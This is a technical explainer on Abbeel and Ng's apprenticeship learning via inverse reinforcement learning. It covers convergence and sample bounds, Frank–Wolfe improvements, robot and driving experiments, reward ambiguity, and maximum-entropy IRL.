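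When μ_E is only an estimate, α can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Suppose measurement errors put the estimate at (0.65, 0.65), a point beyond C that no policy can reach. The first two rounds pick the same roads, but in round 3 the formula gives α = 0.03/0.02 = 1.5, which would mean taking C with probability 150% and tossing the coin between A and B with probability −50%. Zahavy and colleagues therefore set α to the nearest value in the allowed range. With α = 1 the mixture is C, which is as close as any policy can get but still 0.071 from the estimate. If ε is smaller than that, the margin never gets low enough for the loop to stop, and the designer has to end it by hand or limit the number of rounds.

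The two versions can give different results even when μ_E is exact. Suppose the expert takes B on half of its trips and C on the other half, which puts μ_E at (0.3, 0.8). Starting from A, both versions pick B in round 1 and C in round 2. The max-margin version can now use any mixture of the three roads, including the expert's half-and-half, so its margin drops to 0 in round 3. The projection method can only move along the line from its current mixture, a quarter A and three quarters B, towards C. This leaves a margin of 0.066, and one more round reduces it only to 0.062. The exact match doesn't include road A, but each projection update can only shrink A's share, not remove it. Even so, Abbeel and Ng proved that either version gets the margin below any positive ε in a bounded number of rounds.

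## How many rounds and how many demonstrations does the loop need?

If the learner knows μ_E exactly, both versions of the loop bring the margin down to ε or less within

n = O( k/((1−γ)²ε²) · log( k/((1−γ)ε) ) )

rounds, where the O means that the formula leaves out a constant factor. Abbeel and Ng proved this as their first theorem. Halving ε roughly quadruples the number of rounds, and doubling the number of features roughly doubles it. The number of states does not appear, although a larger state space makes each round more expensive.

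### Why every round makes progress

The proof covers one round of the projection method. The current mixture has feature expectations μ̄, and the weights w = μ_E − μ̄ have length t. The inner step finds a policy with feature expectations μ′, and the mixture then moves along p = μ′ − μ̄ to the point closest to μ_E.

The old mixture, the new mixture and μ_E form a right-angled triangle, and the move from the old mixture to the new one has length (w·p)/‖p‖. By Pythagoras' theorem,

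t_new² = t² − (w·p)²/‖p‖²

A round therefore gains most when w·p is large and p is short. The inner step guarantees that w·p is not too small, because its new policy always does at least as well as the expert under the current weights:

w·μ′ ≥ w·μ_E

The proof needs nothing else from the inner step. Subtracting w·μ̄ from both sides gives w·p ≥ w·w = t².

The length of p depends on the size of the polytope. Two policies can differ by at most 1/(1−γ) in each of the k feature expectations, so the distance between them is at most D = √k/(1−γ). Putting both facts into the first formula gives

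t_new² ≤ t² × (1 − t²/D²)

The new point must also be a mixture with no negative probabilities. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, (w·p)² ≤ t²‖p‖², and t² is at most w·p, so w·p ≤ ‖p‖². The step size α = w·p/‖p‖² therefore lies between 0 and 1.

Abbeel and Ng's own lemma, t_new/t ≤ √k/√(k + (1−γ)²t²), is very slightly weaker. The printed version has k in place of √k and k² in place of k, which is still true but would put k² into the theorem. The last lines of their proof use √k, as does the restatement of the lemma in *Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning* (Ambainis and Lim, 2025).

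To count the rounds, suppose that t is still above ε. Each round then multiplies t² by at most 1 − ε²/D², which is less than e^(−ε²/D²). The starting distance is at most D, so after n rounds

t ≤ D × e^(−nε²/(2D²))

The right-hand side falls to ε when n = (2D²/ε²) × log(D/ε), where log is the natural logarithm. Substituting D = √k/(1−γ) gives the theorem's bound with a constant of 2. The proof also covers the max-margin version, because that version uses the mixture of the listed policies nearest to the expert's feature expectations, and the projected point is one of those mixtures.

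On the three roads, with the expert on C and the loop starting on A, the first weights are (−0.4, 0.6) and t² is 0.52. The inner step needs a policy with w·p of at least 0.52, and road B gives 1. The distance falls by 80%, from 0.721 to 0.141. The lemma guarantees a reduction of only 3%, because it allows for a new policy that only just matches the expert's score and lies as far away as the features permit.

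### Eight million rounds or thirty?

Multiplying feature expectations by 1 − γ turns them into weighted per-step averages between 0 and 1, so errors can be compared across discount factors. With 64 features and a scaled error of 0.01, the formula gives 2 × 64/0.0001 × log(800), or about 8.6 million rounds. Abbeel and Ng ran both versions on a grid with 64 features. Their plot covers only 30 rounds, and its scaled distance axis ends at 0.04.

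Part of the difference comes from the features in that experiment. Each one marks a different region of the grid, so exactly one of them is 1 in any state, and the scaled feature expectations always add up to 1. Two such lists are at most √2 apart, while the general bound allows for a distance of √64 = 8. The proof uses k only to bound this distance, so for the grid it can use 2 in place of 64, which still gives a bound of about 200,000 rounds. The rest of the difference comes from the lemma's loose bound on the progress made in each round, as in the three-roads example. The theorem guarantees that the loop ends and indicates how the effort grows, but it is a poor guide to how long a particular run will take.

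The bound also assumes that the learner solves the inner step exactly and knows the new policy's feature expectations exactly. Neither assumption is essential. If the inner step falls short of the best policy by up to ε²/2 under w, then w·p is still at least t²/2 while t is above ε. Each round therefore makes at least a quarter of the guaranteed progress, and about four times as many rounds are enough. Ambainis and Lim allow a general inner error ε_RL. Their bound replaces the ε² in the original denominator with ε² − ε_RL and keeps the logarithm, so the inner error must stay below ε². This requirement is less strict than it looks, because the projection method's weights shrink as the mixture approaches the expert, and the rewards in the inner step shrink with them.

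### Frank–Wolfe and the missing logarithm

Zahavy and colleagues used the link between the projection method and the Frank–Wolfe algorithm to remove the logarithm. To see how the two correspond, consider the function

h(x) = ½‖x − μ_E‖²

and look for the point x of the feature-expectation polytope where it is smallest. The Frank–Wolfe algorithm replaces h by its slope at the current point and finds the point of the polytope where this linear function is lowest. The slope of h at x is x − μ_E, so the algorithm looks for the feature expectations with the highest score under the weights μ_E − x. This is the inner step. The algorithm then moves part of the way towards the point it has found, and choosing the distance that makes h smallest gives the projection method's α.

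A standard result about Frank–Wolfe then limits h after n rounds to a constant times D²/n, so the distance to the expert falls at least as fast as 1/√n, and O(k/((1−γ)²ε²)) rounds are enough. The same bound holds if the learner sets α to 2/(n+1) in round n instead of calculating it, though Zahavy and colleagues prefer the calculated value because it works better in practice.

The one-round lemma also shows where the logarithm came from. The 2004 proof uses the same factor, 1 − ε²/D², for every round, although the factor is much better while the mixture is still far from the expert. Let a = t²/D². The lemma then becomes a_new ≤ a(1 − a), and taking reciprocals gives

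1/a_new ≥ 1/a + 1/(1 − a) ≥ 1/a + 1

So 1/a grows by at least 1 in every round. It starts at 1 or more, and the loop reaches its target when 1/a reaches D²/ε², so the loop needs at most D²/ε² = k/((1−γ)²ε²) rounds. For 64 features and a scaled error of 0.01, this bound is 640,000 rounds instead of 8.6 million. With the grid's smaller polytope, it is 20,000.

Zahavy and colleagues also consider a learner that must estimate its own policies' feature expectations by running the policies in a simulator. A stochastic version of Frank–Wolfe keeps the same rate of progress if the number of simulated drives in each round grows with the square of the round number. The total number of drives over n rounds then grows roughly with n³, so reducing the number of rounds can require a great deal of simulation.

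### Away steps

Even without the logarithm, making ε ten times smaller multiplies the bound on rounds by 100. Syed and Schapire's game-based algorithm reduces the factor k to log k but has the same dependence on ε. Frank–Wolfe is much faster when the target lies well inside the polytope, but the totals of an expert who is optimal for some reward lie on its boundary, and an estimate of them may lie outside it.

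The earlier expert who splits its trips equally between B and C is a slow case. After two rounds, the projection method's mixture is about 23% A, 70% B and 7% C, still 0.066 from the expert. The inner step then alternates between B and C. Each round moves the mixture towards one of them and slightly reduces A's share, and the moves get shorter as the distance falls. Reaching a distance of 0.01 takes about 320 rounds.

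An away step reduces the share of a bad policy directly. Philip Wolfe proposed the idea in 1970, and Zahavy and colleagues apply it to the loop. Each round now has three stages:

1. Run the inner step as before, and note the direction from the current mixture towards the new policy.
2. Among the policies already in the mixture, find the one with the lowest score under the current weights, and note the direction directly away from it.
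3. Choose whichever direction has the higher score under the weights, and move along it to the point closest to the expert, stopping early if a probability would become negative. A policy whose probability reaches zero leaves the mixture.

In round 3 of the example, the weights are about (0.026, 0.060). The direction towards B scores 0.009 and the direction away from A scores 0.026, so the method moves away from A. This reduces the distance to 0.061, only slightly better than the 0.062 from an ordinary round. But away steps keep removing a roughly constant fraction of A's share, while ordinary rounds remove less and less. With away steps, the method reaches a distance of 0.01 after about 40 rounds instead of 320.

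This is an example of a geometric rate, at which the error shrinks by at least a fixed factor per round. The guarantee that Zahavy and colleagues give is

h after n rounds ≤ (h at the start) × e^(−ρn), with ρ = (1−γ)²C²/(8k)

Here C is the polytope's facial distance. Each face of the polytope (a corner, an edge or a flat side) is some distance from the nearest mixture of the corners not on it, and the facial distance is the smallest of these distances. For the three roads it is 0.141, the distance from the corner labelled C to the edge between A and B. A flatter triangle would have a smaller facial distance.

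At a geometric rate, each further tenfold reduction in ε adds the same number of rounds, but that number can be very large. On the three roads, ρ is about 0.0003, and the formula gives a limit of about 30,000 rounds for the run that takes 40. This guarantee improves on the ordinary one only when ε is less than about a quarter of the facial distance. Nobody running the loop on a large problem would know the facial distance, since finding it from the definition requires the polytope's corners and faces. Zahavy and colleagues suggest, as future work, bounding it using properties of the MDP.

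They compared the projection method with and without away steps on two small tasks, averaging ten runs of each. On a 5×5 grid, an agent looked for a single rewarding cell and returned to the start after reaching it. On a simulated three-lane motorway, the features were speed, collisions and driving off the road. In both tasks the inner step used Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method. The learner estimated feature expectations from 300 simulated runs of 50 steps on the grid and 1,000 of 40 steps on the motorway. The method performed clearly better with away steps during the 100 rounds on the grid and the 50 rounds on the motorway.

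The advantage also grew with more computing time for the inner step and the estimates, as expected if errors in these were hiding part of the difference. But both tasks are tiny, and the comparison leaves out the max-margin version, which can already drop a bad policy immediately. Away steps are therefore most attractive to someone who wants to avoid the quadratic program.

### How many demonstrations are enough?

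All of this takes μ_E, or an estimate of it, as given. Abbeel and Ng's second theorem concerns the estimate. The learner gets within ε of the expert's value under any true weights allowed by the model, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of recorded trajectories is

m ≥ 2k/(ε(1−γ))² × log(2k/δ)

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality. This limits the chance that the average of m independent numbers between 0 and 1 misses its expected value by more than τ to at most 2e^(−2τ²m). For a single feature, each trajectory supplies one such number, its discounted total multiplied by 1 − γ. With k features, the chance that at least one average misses by more than τ is at most k times as large:

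2k × e^(−2τ²m)

Let τ = (1−γ)ε/(2√k). If the error in each scaled feature estimate is at most τ, then after undoing the scaling, each entry is within ε/(2√k) of its true value, and the whole vector is within √k × ε/(2√k) = ε/2 in Euclidean distance. Requiring the chance of failure to be at most δ and solving for m gives the bound. The learner then runs the loop until its margin is at most ε/2, so the two errors add up to at most ε.

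The printed proof covers only estimates inside the polytope. For an estimate outside it, the inequality w·μ′ ≥ w·μ_E can fail, because there may be no policy that scores as well as the estimate. In a longer version of the paper, Abbeel and Ng prove that the loop still converges to a small ball around the estimate in this case.

With 64 features, a scaled error of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives 12,800 × log(2,560), or about 100,000 demonstrations. No one is likely to collect that many from a human driver, and Abbeel and Ng used one two-minute simulated drive for each driving style. The bound is so large because, like the bound on rounds, it has to hold for the worst features and the most erratic expert.

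Still, this formula does not depend on the number of states either. The learner estimates k totals, and it does not need to see what the expert does in each state because it can work out the consequences of a policy from the transition probabilities or a simulator. Learners without that access can need many more demonstrations. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) constructs a family of two-step tasks in which any method that learns from demonstrations alone needs a number of them proportional to the number of states, even though the learner can narrow the expert's value function down to two candidates in advance.

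### Tighter bounds from 2025 and 2026

A consistent expert needs fewer demonstrations than an erratic one. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace the worst-case range of the features with the variance of the expert's feature totals, for tasks of fixed length. Let σ² be the sum of these variances over the k features. When the learner picks the policy closest to the estimate, its shortfall in value is at most a constant times

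√( σ² log(2/δ)/m ) + B log(2/δ)/m

where B limits the length of the list of totals from any one trajectory. There is no log k, because the inequality treats the whole list at once instead of one feature at a time. If σ² is as large as the features allow, the result is about the same as in 2004, except for the smaller logarithm. For an expert whose totals are nearly the same on every trip, the first term almost disappears, and the error falls like 1/m instead of 1/√m.

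In the grid with 64 regions, the scaled totals add up to 1 on every trajectory, so σ² is at most 1, whereas 64 unrelated features could have a total variance of 16. The inequality behind the new bound therefore requires about 3,500 demonstrations, while Hoeffding's, which allows for the worst case, requires 100,000. If the expert always takes road C, the variance is zero and one complete recording determines μ_E.

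Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also point out that their bound contains no compounding error of the kind that can ruin a cloned policy. This result depends on the learner knowing the dynamics and on the true reward being a weighted sum of the chosen features. They also prove that, for a variant of the method that rewards randomness in the policy, the squared error in the estimated weights falls like 1/m, and that no method can achieve a faster rate. The error itself therefore falls like 1/√m, so the 1/m rate does not contradict the slower rate for the policy's value.

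If the expert's behaviour varies, the 1/ε² in the number of demonstrations appears unavoidable. Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), in *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, study a learner that sees only feature lists sampled from the expert's behaviour. With weights of length at most 1, their algorithm needs about 1/((1−γ)²ε²) samples, ignoring logarithms, and they prove that no algorithm can improve on this by more than constant and logarithmic factors. The factor k is absent because they limit the length of the whole feature list, not each entry. Their hardest example has two states, and the expert spends only slightly more than half of its time in the better one. Identifying the better state is like finding which way a slightly biased coin leans, and it takes about 1/ε² samples even if the learner can experiment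 in the environment without limit.

The expert in that example is deterministic, so a learner that could see its actions would need only about 1/ε samples. Learning from states alone makes the loop usable with video of a drive, but in this case it takes more demonstrations. Seeing the actions does not always help. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) gives a lower bound of order σ_E²/ε² demonstrations, where σ_E² is the variance of the expert's return, for learners that see the actions and can also interact with the environment.

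## How well did it work on grids, simulated driving and robots?

Abbeel and Ng first tested the loop on a grid, where they could set a true reward, hide it from the learner and score the result against it. The grid has 128 by 128 cells. The agent tries to move up, down, left or right, but with 30% probability the action fails and it moves at random. Each of the 64 features marks a region of 16 by 16 cells, and the discount factor is 0.99.

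For each test, every region had a 10% chance of carrying a reward, so about six did on average. Abbeel and Ng drew the sizes of the rewards at random, threw out grids with fewer than two rewarding regions, and scaled the weights to add up to 1. The expert followed the optimal policy, and the learner knew the transition probabilities and solved every inner step exactly. These conditions were close to ideal for the method, because the true reward was a weighted sum of the learner's features and the expert made no mistakes.

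### Results on the grid

In the first experiment, the learner also knew the expert's feature expectations exactly. Over 40 runs, the max-margin and projection versions approached the expert at similar speeds, with the projection version slightly faster. The projection version can be faster even though the max-margin version always uses the best available mixture of its policies, because the two versions choose different weights and so collect different policies.

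In the second experiment, the learner had to estimate the expert's totals from demonstrations, and Abbeel and Ng varied the number of demonstrations from 1 to 100,000. They compared the loop with three simple ways of copying the expert and averaged the results over 20 grids. The first repeats the expert's action in any cell where it has seen the expert and acts at random everywhere else. The other two learn a single rule for each region. The second takes each action as often as the expert did in that region, and the third always takes the expert's most common action there.

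The algorithm came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, far fewer than the copying methods needed or the theorem requires in the worst case. It needed even fewer when Abbeel and Ng specified which regions had rewards, but not how large the rewards were.

The cell-by-cell copier learns slowly because there are 16,384 cells and a 100-step demonstration visits at most about 100 of them. The two region-based copiers learn faster at first because they generalise from one cell to the rest of its region, but they can never match the expert, however many demonstrations they see. The expert stays in a rewarding region by moving right near the left edge and left near the right edge. A copier with one rule for the whole region can't do both, and if it always moves right, it soon leaves the region.

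Two details of the comparison favour the loop. Abbeel and Ng scored the loop by the best policy on its list, which they could identify only because they knew the true reward. The loop also used the transition probabilities, which the copiers did not. The experiment therefore shows how many demonstrations a learner can save if it already knows those probabilities.

### Five styles of driving

For the second test, Abbeel and Ng built a driving simulator. The car travels on a three-lane motorway at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic. Its five actions are steering to each of the three lanes and driving off the road on the left or the right. Since the car can't brake, leaving the road is sometimes the only way to avoid a crash. Five of the 15 features record the car's lane or side of the road, and the other ten record the distance to the nearest car in the same lane.

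One of the two researchers demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each, which gave 1,200 samples per style at ten per second. The "nice" driver avoids collisions above all and prefers lanes further to the right. The "nasty" driver hits as many cars as possible. The third driver keeps to the right lane but leaves the road to avoid cars. The fourth drives off the road on the right and returns to the right lane to hit cars. The fifth stays in the middle lane and ignores other cars. The researchers ran the loop for 30 rounds on each style, using a simplified, discretised version of the simulator for the inner step. They then looked through the resulting policies and picked one for each style.

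The table gives the share of time that the teacher and the chosen policy spent in each situation, with the teacher first.

| Style | Colliding | Middle lane | Right lane | Off road, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.203 / 0.229 | 0.598 / 0.604 | 0.066 / 0.076 |
| Nasty | 0.117 / 0.133 | 0.467 / 0.320 | 0.470 / 0.576 | 0.000 / 0.000 |
| Right lane, nice | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.003 / 0.000 | 0.706 / 0.745 | 0.291 / 0.255 |
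| Right lane, nasty | 0.060 / 0.057 | 0.003 / 0.000 | 0.291 / 0.267 | 0.706 / 0.733 |
| Middle lane | 0.060 / 0.054 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 |

Four of the styles match well, with a distance between teacher and learner of about 0.05 or less over the six features that Abbeel and Ng printed. For the nasty driver the distance is about 0.19, mostly because the learner spends less time in the middle lane and more in the right lane. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers the best mixture of the policies on the list, because here a person picked a single policy. Two minutes of driving is also a short sample of a style that depends on where the next car is.

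The nasty learner also spends more of its time colliding than its teacher does, 13.3% against 11.7%. It may therefore perform better than the teacher if the aim is to hit as many cars as possible, but Abbeel and Ng never specified a true reward for driving, so they couldn't score the policies. They judged the results by eye and reported that the learner reproduced every style "qualitatively". They also didn't train a cloned policy on the same two minutes of driving, so the experiment can't show whether inferring a reward worked better than copying the actions.

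The weights behind the chosen policies mostly look sensible, though Abbeel and Ng point out that their theory does not guarantee this. For the nice driver, collisions have a weight of −0.077, the right lane 0.032 and the other two lanes about 0.008 each. For the driver who ignores other cars, the weight on collisions is close to zero, at 0.009, and the weight on the middle lane is 0.813.

### From simulators to real machines

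Over the next few years, researchers applied these ideas to taxi drivers' routes and to several real machines. Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006), in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, had a pilot fly a radio-controlled helicopter to help them find a model of its dynamics and a reward. Reinforcement learning then produced controllers for a flip, a roll and two kinds of funnel, in which the helicopter flies sideways in a circle. No one had completed these four manoeuvres autonomously on a real helicopter before. Abbeel, Dolgov and colleagues (2008), in *Apprenticeship learning for motion planning, with application to parking lot navigation*, worked on a robotic car navigating a car park. The car's motion planner has to balance several criteria, and their algorithm inferred the trade-offs from a few demonstrated trajectories.

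A more detailed test used LittleDog, a robot with four legs and 12 motorised joints that had to walk across rough terrain. Even an expert finds it hard to demonstrate the best foot placements along the whole route, so Kolter, Abbeel and Ng (2007), in *Hierarchical Apprenticeship Learning, with Application to Quadruped Locomotion*, split the task into two levels. A high-level planner chooses a path for the robot's body, and a low-level planner chooses footsteps along that path. The features include the slope and roughness of the ground around each foot and the size of the triangle formed by the three feet on the ground.

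The expert gives separate advice at each level, but both kinds constrain the same weights w. At the low level, the expert looks at a bad step and marks where the foot should have gone. If s′ is the state after the marked step and s″ is any other state the robot could have reached, then

w·φ(s′) ≥ w·φ(s″) + 1 − ξ

At the high level, the expert demonstrates a whole path for the body, and its feature totals should beat those of every other path:

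w·μ̂_E ≥ w·μ(π) + 1 − η

The numbers ξ and η are zero or more and let the advice be slightly wrong, with a penalty. The method links the levels by assuming that the reward of a body position is the average reward of the foot positions that go with it. There are too many possible paths to list, so the program adds them one at a time, much as the 2004 loop does, until the best path for the current weights no longer violates the inequality.

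Kolter and colleagues spent about ten minutes demonstrating one path and 20 footsteps to the robot on an easy training terrain. They then tested it on that terrain and a much harder one.

| Advice | Training terrain | Test terrain |
|---|---|---|
| Path and footsteps | 31.03 s | 35.25 s |
| Footsteps only | 33.46 s | 45.70 s |
| Path only | fell | fell |
| None | 40.25 s | fell |

The same group had earlier spent several weeks tuning a controller by hand, and none of the hand-tuned versions did significantly better than the one learned from ten minutes of advice. This is probably the best early evidence that demonstrating a task can be easier than writing down its reward.

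The robot experiment is weaker evidence for feature matching. The path-only version is the closest to the original loop because it learns only from feature totals, and on the easy terrain it did worse than the robot did with no learning. One path for the body contains little information about where to put each foot, and many different weights fit it. Most of the improvement came from the footstep labels, which compare single states directly. The path helped on the hard terrain, where the robot took a very roundabout route without it.

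### When the features are the weak point

In all of these projects, engineers who understood the task chose the features. Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010), in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested a less convenient list of features. Their simulated motorway has a "lawful" driver, who drives fast except in the right lane, and an "outlaw", who drives fast except near police cars.

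No weighted sum of a speed feature and a police feature can express the outlaw's rule. Suppose one feature is 1 when the car is going fast, with weight a, and the other is 1 when a police car is near, with weight b. On an open road, the reward is a for going fast and 0 for going slowly. Near a police car, it is a + b for going fast and b for going slowly. Going fast adds a in both cases, so the reward favors speeding everywhere if a is positive and nowhere if a is negative. A negative b doesn't help, since it gives the driver a reason to get past the police quickly. The designer needs a third feature that is 1 only when the car is going fast and a police car is near.

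Levine and colleagues' algorithm, FIRL, finds such combinations automatically. It starts from a large collection of simple features and joins those relevant to the expert's behaviour with a logical "and". The next table compares FIRL with other methods on the lawful driver. Maximum margin planning is a later method that also uses a linear reward, and its boosted version adds new features by training classifiers. For the boosted version in the table, Levine and colleagues started from a single feature they knew to be relevant, the one for driving at the lowest speed.

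| Method | Expert's actions mispredicted | Distance in feature expectations | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0% | 0 | 2.410 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.314 |
| Boosted, from the speed feature | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.410 |
| Maximum margin planning | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.068 |
| Abbeel and Ng | 38.6% | 0.202 | 1.054 |
| Random | 42.7% | 0.220 | 1.053 |

Abbeel and Ng's method barely beats the random baseline here, and its car drives at less than half the expert's speed. Levine and colleagues attribute much of the linear planner's trouble to the many irrelevant features on the list, which probably affect Abbeel and Ng's method too. The boosted method matches the expert's average speed exactly, but videos show it sometimes speeding in the right lane, which the lawful driver never does. FIRL gets more than a fifth of the expert's actions wrong but still comes close to the expert on both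 of the other measures.

The 2004 loop provably drives this distance towards zero, but only for a mixture of policies in the world where it was trained, so a distance of 0.202 does not contradict the proof. Levine and colleagues wanted rewards that carry over to new roads, so they filmed all the policies on a stretch of motorway that was not used in training. Their follow-up, *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2011), scored each method by the single best policy for its learned reward, which the proof does not cover either. They replaced the weighted sum with a Gaussian process, a flexible model that can fit curved and interacting effects, and the largest gains on the motorway came on new roads. They acknowledged choosing tests that are hard for linear rewards, and they expected an older linear method to do about as well as theirs when good features were already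 available.

Good features are rarely available from the start. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) say it is impossible to specify all the relevant features of real-world tasks in advance, so they have people teach the robot the missing ones. *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Baimukashev and colleagues, 2024) selects features automatically and recovers rewards that capture the expert's policy on increasingly complex control tasks.

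### Robot swarms

*Show me what you want* (Gharbi, Kuckling and colleagues, 2023) applies the original loop to swarm robotics. An engineer can program only the individual robots, but the goal concerns the whole group, and writing that goal as a formula takes some mathematical skill. The paper's method, Demo-Cho, lets the user show where the robots should end up. It works with 20 small two-wheeled robots in an arena of about five square metres.

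The program generates the features automatically from the arena. It measures how close every robot is to each black or white patch on the floor, and how close each robot is to its nearest neighbour. Since the robots are interchangeable, it sorts each group of measurements from nearest to farthest, so a feature might describe whichever robot is third-closest to a patch. This gives 40 to 100 features, depending on the mission. A support vector machine sets the weights, as in 2004. For the inner step, an existing design program called Chocolate assembles a controller from ready-made behaviours and tests it in simulation.

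Gharbi and colleagues tried four missions from earlier work, such as gathering on a black patch or spreading out while avoiding forbidden areas. Each mission already had a formula for measuring success, so they could use it to score the results. Abbeel and Ng had no such formula for their driving styles. In simulation, Demo-Cho learned from five demonstrations per mission and did about as well as Chocolate, which was given the formula. All the methods did worse on real robots, but Demo-Cho still did about as well as Chocolate.

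Demo-Cho's disadvantage was computing time. It ran for 50 rounds of 10,000 simulations each, or 500,000 in total, while Chocolate ran 10,000. Most of Demo-Cho's simulations may have been unnecessary, since the swarm usually reproduced the demonstrations well after ten rounds and rarely improved after 40.

In the mission with forbidden areas, the learned weights rewarded having a robot close to each forbidden area, the opposite of what one would expect. This is probably because a well-spread swarm always has some robot near each area, so the demonstrations contain this pattern. Apart from two outliers, the swarm still performed satisfactorily.

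The 2004 loop is no longer used for most of the other tasks. In 2025 and 2026, driving systems mostly rely on large neural networks trained on recorded driving, often with some reinforcement learning in simulation. Legged robots usually learn by trial and error in fast simulators, with rewards that engineers still write and adjust by hand. For swarms, *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms* (2026) uses demonstrations from humans and from already trained policies. The reward comes from a discriminator, a classifier that learns to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's.

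## Does the loop recover the reward the expert was following?

The loop does not generally recover the expert's reward. It is only guaranteed to find a policy that scores about as well as the expert's, and many rewards lead to the same policy. Suppose the expert on the three roads always takes road C, and the weights are scaled to add up to 1. If the weight on speed is w₁, road A has a value of w₁, road B has 1 − w₁, and road C has 0.6 whatever w₁ is, so C is the best road for every w₁ from 0.4 to 0.6. An expert with a speed weight of 0.42 drives the same way as one with 0.58, so recording more trips would not narrow the range.

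The width of the range depends on which road the expert takes. Road C is the only best road when both weights are positive and similar, but road A is best for weights of (1, 0), (1, −5) and (−1, −5). A driver with the last pair dislikes speed but takes the motorway because they dislike scenery more. If all directions of the weight vector were equally likely, A and B would each be best about 47% of the time and C about 6%, so an expert who takes C reveals much more about their weights than one who takes A.

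Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, describe such ranges for any MDP with a linear reward. Each alternative to the expert's action gives one inequality, which requires the feature expectations after the expert's action to score at least as high as those after the alternative. Each inequality rules out half of all weight vectors, and the compatible weights are those that remain. The paper shows that some ambiguity remains in a single environment even with unlimited feedback.

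They also compared kinds of feedback. With only five queries, demonstrations narrowed the possible weights most, because one demonstration implies many inequalities. With unlimited queries, asking the expert to compare pairs of trajectories worked best. On the three roads, a trip on C shows that the expert prefers C to both A and B, but only a comparison can show whether the expert prefers A or B, and the answer would halve the range.

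### The reward as a classifier

The loop's weights can even fall outside the range. In round 1 of the earlier run, the learner had compared the expert only with a driver on A, and its weights were (−0.55, 0.83), with the wrong sign for speed. The round 2 weights of (0.71, 0.71) are inside the range, but the loop would have produced the same weights for an expert whose true speed share was 0.42 or 0.58, because the weights depend only on where the three roads lie.

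Abbeel and Ng call the choice of weights an inverse reinforcement learning step, but warn that their algorithm "does not necessarily recover the underlying reward function correctly". Their guarantee relies only on matching the feature expectations.

Paul Christiano, in Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, suggests thinking of the reward as a classifier. In each round, the loop trains a classifier to tell the expert from every policy found so far. The reinforcement learning algorithm then looks for a policy that the classifier labels as the expert. The training has to include all the earlier policies because the classifier and the policy could cycle if it included only the latest one. Under this view of the reward, Road B scored higher than the expert's own road in round 1 because it looks even less like A.

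The distinction matters when the learner can't do everything the expert can. Christiano's example is a video game in which a human player sometimes collects a star that the learner never manages to reach. Collecting a star then identifies the player as human, so the classifier may reward little else. A learner trained on it may end up with very few points, even if it could have matched the human's score. Christiano suggests that the human inspect the classifier, stop collecting stars and demonstrate again. The 2004 guarantee doesn't cover this case because it relies on the inner step being able to do at least as well as the expert under any weights.

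### Rewards that fail in a new environment

A wrong reward does no harm as long as the learner matches the expert on the same roads. If road C closes, however, an expert with weights of (0.6, 0.4) moves to A, which has a value of 0.6. A learner with weights of (0.4, 0.6), which fit the old demonstrations equally well, moves to B and gets 0.4 under the expert's weights. The loop's weights from round 2 don't determine which road to take, because they give A and B the same value.

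Some differences between rewards are harmless everywhere. Choose a function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to every state, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from a state s to the next state s′. Over a whole drive, almost all the additions cancel:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = −Φ(s₀)

The policy has no influence on the first state, so every policy's value changes by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. This kind of change to the reward is called reward shaping, and engineers often use it to give a learner hints along the way. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) gives the proof that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged under any transition probabilities.

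The problem arises when a learned reward depends only on the state and the action, not on the next state s′. In the three-road example, let Φ be 2 on road A and 0 elsewhere. With γ = 0.5, turning onto A then gives a bonus of 0.5 × 2 = 1, and every step on A gives a penalty of 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 1. The discounted penalties add up to 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1, so they cancel the bonus.

Suppose that roadworks swap two exits, so that the exit for A leads to B and vice versa. A learner that has attached the bonus to the old exit for A still collects it there, but arrives on B, where there are no charges. If the expert's weights are (0.5, 0.5), this exit scores 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 under the learned reward, while C scores 0.6. The learner therefore chooses B over C, although B is worth only 0.5 to the expert. No demonstration from before the roadworks could have revealed this mistake.

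### Taking the most random match

The maximum-entropy method of Ziebart and colleagues chooses, among all distributions over paths that match the expert's totals, the most random one. This choice also produces a reward. In a world without chance events, let p(ζ) be the probability of a path ζ and f(ζ) its feature totals. The problem is then

maximise −Σ p(ζ) log p(ζ)

subject to Σ p(ζ) f(ζ) = μ_E and Σ p(ζ) = 1

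A standard way to solve it is to attach a price, called a Lagrange multiplier, to each condition and add the conditions to the objective. Let w be the list of prices for the k features, and λ the price for the condition that the probabilities add up to 1:

−Σ p(ζ) log p(ζ) + w·(Σ p(ζ) f(ζ) − μ_E) + λ(Σ p(ζ) − 1)

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each p(ζ) is zero:

−log p(ζ) − 1 + w·f(ζ) + λ = 0

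Solving for p(ζ) gives

p(ζ) = e^(w·f(ζ)) / Z(w)

where Z(w) is the sum of e^(w·f(ζ)) over all paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The probability of a path depends on its features only through w·f(ζ), the total reward it would earn under weights w. The Lagrange multipliers are therefore the reward weights, although the problem never mentioned a reward.

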